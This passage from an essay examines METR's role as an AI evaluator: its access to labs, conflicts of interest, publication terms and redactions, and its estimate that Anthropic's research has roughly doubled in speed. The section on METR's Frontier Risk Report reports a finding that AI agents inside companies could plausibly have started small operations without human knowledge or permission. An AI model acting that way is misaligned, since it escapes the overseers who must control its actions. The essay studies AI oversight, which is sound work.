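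Barnes does not seem to have replied to the essay itself, but she answered a broader version of the objection in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded shortly before the graph came out. She said she used to think of safety research as moving at a fixed speed, so anything that sped up AI development made matters worse. She had come to think that the speed of both depends on how aware people are of what AI can do, because awareness attracts investment but also brings in safety researchers and makes laws possible.

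Barnes thought that publishing results about what models can do was likely to bring adequate laws forward by more than it brought dangerous models forward. Companies already know what their models can do and will happily show investors and recruits, while governments and the public would otherwise not know. She said that "security by obscurity" about what models can do "is not a great safety strategy". To take invented numbers, if publication meant that dangerous models arrived in 57 months instead of 60, and adequate laws in 54 instead of 63, the world would have less time but be better prepared.

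Barnes also thought it a little conceited to suppose that METR's small team could noticeably speed up companies worth billions. If its tests were that useful, she argued, METR should be able to sell them to those companies for a great deal of money. This argument has some merit, although METR sometimes gets more out of models than others had. On one benchmark for making machine-learning code run faster, published results showed gains of 1 to 5 percent. After a METR researcher spent four weeks on the problem, models could roughly double the code's speed. Barnes expected companies with a commercial interest in such work to do better still, but agreed that smaller developers might learn something.

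The argument from METR's small size works less well against the essay, because a team too small to do much of the industry's engineering can still publish a graph that many people see.

Barnes also differs from pause campaigners because she cares more about having safeguards in time than about the speed of AI development itself. When her interviewer suggested banning the use of AI to improve AI, she worried that a ban could lead to a sudden jump later, and she thought AI research was hard to separate from ordinary coding tools. But she conceded that in practice the safeguards would not be ready if AI began rapidly improving itself.

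### Who acts on the results?

Her reply depends on someone outside the companies acting on the information. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that anyone will. In an online exchange about an AI benchmark, she wrote that people had once expected test results to shock lawmakers into action, but that "no scientific result" would replace the work of advocates. In her view, AI is too unfamiliar and has too little legal precedent for findings to be enough on their own, so they have to come with recommendations, policies and a means of enforcement.

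Jim Babcock replied that experts need evaluations to know what is going on, so advocacy is not the only reason to run them. Another participant was losing hope that benchmarks would ever influence policymakers, but still thought benchmarks could help researchers judge when AI might be able to do safety work. Babcock's answer is a good reason to make measurements but a weaker reason to publicize them, since a few hundred experts could learn the results without a famous graph.

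Barnes wants to inform the wider public, and she told 80,000 Hours that people should be "very alarmed". But she also said that METR aims to be a neutral technical adviser, and that campaigning and holding companies to their promises are among the jobs it doesn't do and other people need to take on. So she and Elmore agree that measurement alone is not enough. If nobody else campaigns, Barnes's case for publishing is weaker, because investors don't need a campaign to act on good news.

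METR also publishes results that are bad news for investors. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a web summary of METR's work, reports that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 percent in METR's trial. METR later described the result more mildly, saying it had found little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks, at a time when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. An organization that wanted to excite investors would hardly have published this. But METR had already reported the result when Sequoia recommended betting on the curve.

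METR also used the trial's finding in its reassurances, citing it in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as one reason to doubt that OpenAI's next models would make AI research ten times faster. The trial covered tools from early 2025, which soon went out of date. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was probably the main reason progress at Anthropic was continuing at its faster pace.

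## Can METR hold companies to account while depending on them for access?

METR can now publish findings that a company dislikes, but it cannot make the company act on them, and it needs the company's permission to see private evidence. Barnes has said bluntly that METR's early work carried little authority.

### What Barnes said METR was not doing

In the post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Barnes wrote that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", though some people thought it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. She called METR's tests of those models informal pilots or research collaborations. Her staff worked under nondisclosure agreements, so they had no right to share their findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

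The team also lacked the access it needed for a proper test. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to draw out its abilities) and never saw the version OpenAI released, which had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the team would need both fine-tuning and access to the released version before anyone could reliably judge that version's risky abilities.

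In a forum comment, Barnes said she wrote the post to dispel the idea that METR officially oversaw all the companies and would speak up if it saw something alarming. "We also don't want to accidentally safety-wash," she wrote. This is probably her most direct reply to the charge, and she treats the danger as real. METR's position had not improved much by 2025, when she told 80,000 Hours that confidentiality terms left it without formal authorization to raise an alarm.

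A disclaimer only helps people who see it. In November 2026, AP (2026) attributed METR's findings about Anthropic to "an independent monitoring group", which is close to the impression Barnes had tried to correct. METR had much better access by then, so the description was less wrong than it would have been for the GPT-4 tests.

Barnes also wrote in her comment that METR could not promise thorough tests of every leading company's models at short notice, and that she understood why companies found this annoying. But she thought their reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's size. Some useful jobs needed little labor, such as reviewing a draft RSP or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its testing. She thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside evaluation if someone could do it.

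### Amodei's offer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed something close to the last of those jobs, on a larger scale. In an essay that Gyges quotes, he said each leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. He cited bank supervision as a precedent.

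Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, and talk to staff. This would partly address Barnes's complaint that companies test too late. An assessor who arrives two weeks before a release is unlikely to learn what the model has been doing inside the company for the previous two months.

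On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR's team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six METR employees equipment and a workspace, but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed instead that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

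Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei's essay, by contrast, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder for a group as small as METR to compare companies.

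Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. One example is figures on how much AI speeds up a company's research. Competitors could use them to learn which methods work, and the public could use them to learn how soon the company might lose control of the process.

### Gyges's objections

Gyges thinks METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with this access. Some of the objections concern money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, which sell the use of their models in units called tokens. Gyges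 thinks these are worth millions of dollars, and argues that an organization that turns down a company's cash but takes its main product is not independent.

METR discloses that it receives free tokens but doesn't give their value on its website. It could probably pay for many of them, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But METR can't buy access to models that companies don't sell, so its dependence on their permission is a bigger problem than its dependence on free tokens.

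Gyges also traces a less direct link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but says that METR received ten million dollars from a program that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research organization. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

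METR's funding page names more than a dozen supporters without mentioning RAND or Coefficient, but the list ends with "many others", so either could still have funded METR. If Gyges is right about the grant, some of METR's money came from people who profit when Anthropic does well, but the grant would not give Anthropic any say over METR's budget.

METR looks fairly independent compared with Anthropic's other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

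The blogger Gyges considers METR's social ties to be the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, found that some White House officials and AI executives also regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. She noted that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models.

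METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Barnes made a binding pledge to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI shares, and later sold all of them to avoid a real or apparent conflict. These steps are sensible, but disclosing a friendship doesn't tell readers how much it softened a judgment. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could easily afford that, and the review would be more convincing than METR's own account.

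Another concern is the size of METR's staff, which Gyges puts at about 35. That is about right, since METR's website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff besides its leaders and policy staff. Gyges also doubted that METR had enough people working on evaluations for a poker game, which was unfair given the six at Anthropic. But Anthropic has thousands of employees, so six outsiders will miss most of what goes on there, even though they can pick important questions and examine the answers closely.

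The strongest objection seems to be that Anthropic can revoke the whole arrangement, which Gyges mentions last and treats as the least of the objections. Even if METR hired only people with no friends in the industry, paid for every token and grew to ten times its size, Anthropic could still send METR's staff home. A bank can't do that to a government supervisor. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, where Campos works, made a similar point to Curi about the companies' voluntary efforts at transparency, calling them good but "only based on their goodwill". Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic after Amodei's pledge, which gives METR a little leverage, though far less than a law would.

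Gyges also calls the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, and METR complicit for not correcting it. There is no evidence of malice. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei cites banking as a precedent for placing supervisors among employees, and doesn't say that METR would have a regulator's powers. Still, people trust bank supervisors mainly because of those powers, so the comparison could easily mislead. In its principles for working with companies, published in October, METR disclaims any "assurance of safety". Anyone who reads them will know not to treat METR's presence at Anthropic as a guarantee.

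### Who decides what METR can publish?

METR's terms have improved since the GPT-4 tests, though not steadily. Some of its later agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval, which amounted to a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used them, but had no right to veto the report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

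Any of the four companies could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its private information, and the public might never have learned that it had taken part. A company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to leave. Companies could also redact their private information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

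In the same report, METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its choices. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stood by its conclusions, and these choices need not have made any of them false. But a comparison would have helped regulators or customers put pressure on the worst company. A reader commented under METR's post, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

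Barnes had described this kind of pressure in an earlier comment about why researchers hesitate to criticize AI companies. A company that takes offense may be less keen to collaborate, stricter about confidentiality, or harder on the critic's colleagues. Her other reasons were confidentiality agreements and the wish to be a neutral expert rather than an advocate. She liked Christiano's idea for avoiding some of these problems. A company would mark certain public statements, and its employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to see. Unlike METR, the employees would not need to ask for access. Barnes thought a promise to stop development at a given capability level would be an excellent statement to mark.

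In September 2026, after the Frontier Risk Report, METR accepted weaker terms for a smaller evaluation. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. It isn't surprising that Anthropic could edit a summary written for its own document about the model, but readers can't assume that everything under METR's name is equally independent.

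METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, issued an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR could not require this, so its influence came from having read the private evidence and being allowed to say that the argument was inadequate.

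### The November assessment

METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic was a harder test of the new terms because it dealt with information that competitors would badly want. The work began on August 12, before Amodei's pledge, and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says it took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

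METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed covered only well-specified tasks and used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

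METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace *r*. Taken as a simple share of the extra speed, AI's contribution is

0.8 × (*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.3, AI adds only 0.24 to Anthropic's pace. If *r* is 2, AI adds 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without it. If *r* is 3, AI adds 1.6, more than doubling what the pace would otherwise have been. Readers would want to see evidence that might show which case is closest to the truth.

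Most of the text is missing because Anthropic removed what it said was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. The full text might therefore not settle the question, but other experts could at least have used it to check whether METR's reading was reasonable.

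Even so, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. Anthropic's public report in August had described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate but left readers with the wrong idea of how close the company was to a factor of 2. An outsider without access could not have pointed this out, and neither could METR under the terms of the GPT-4 tests.

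On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she added, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

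Her reason is a serious one for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material was redacted for each purpose. White did not offer to let the committee read the report in confidence, which might have met both concerns.
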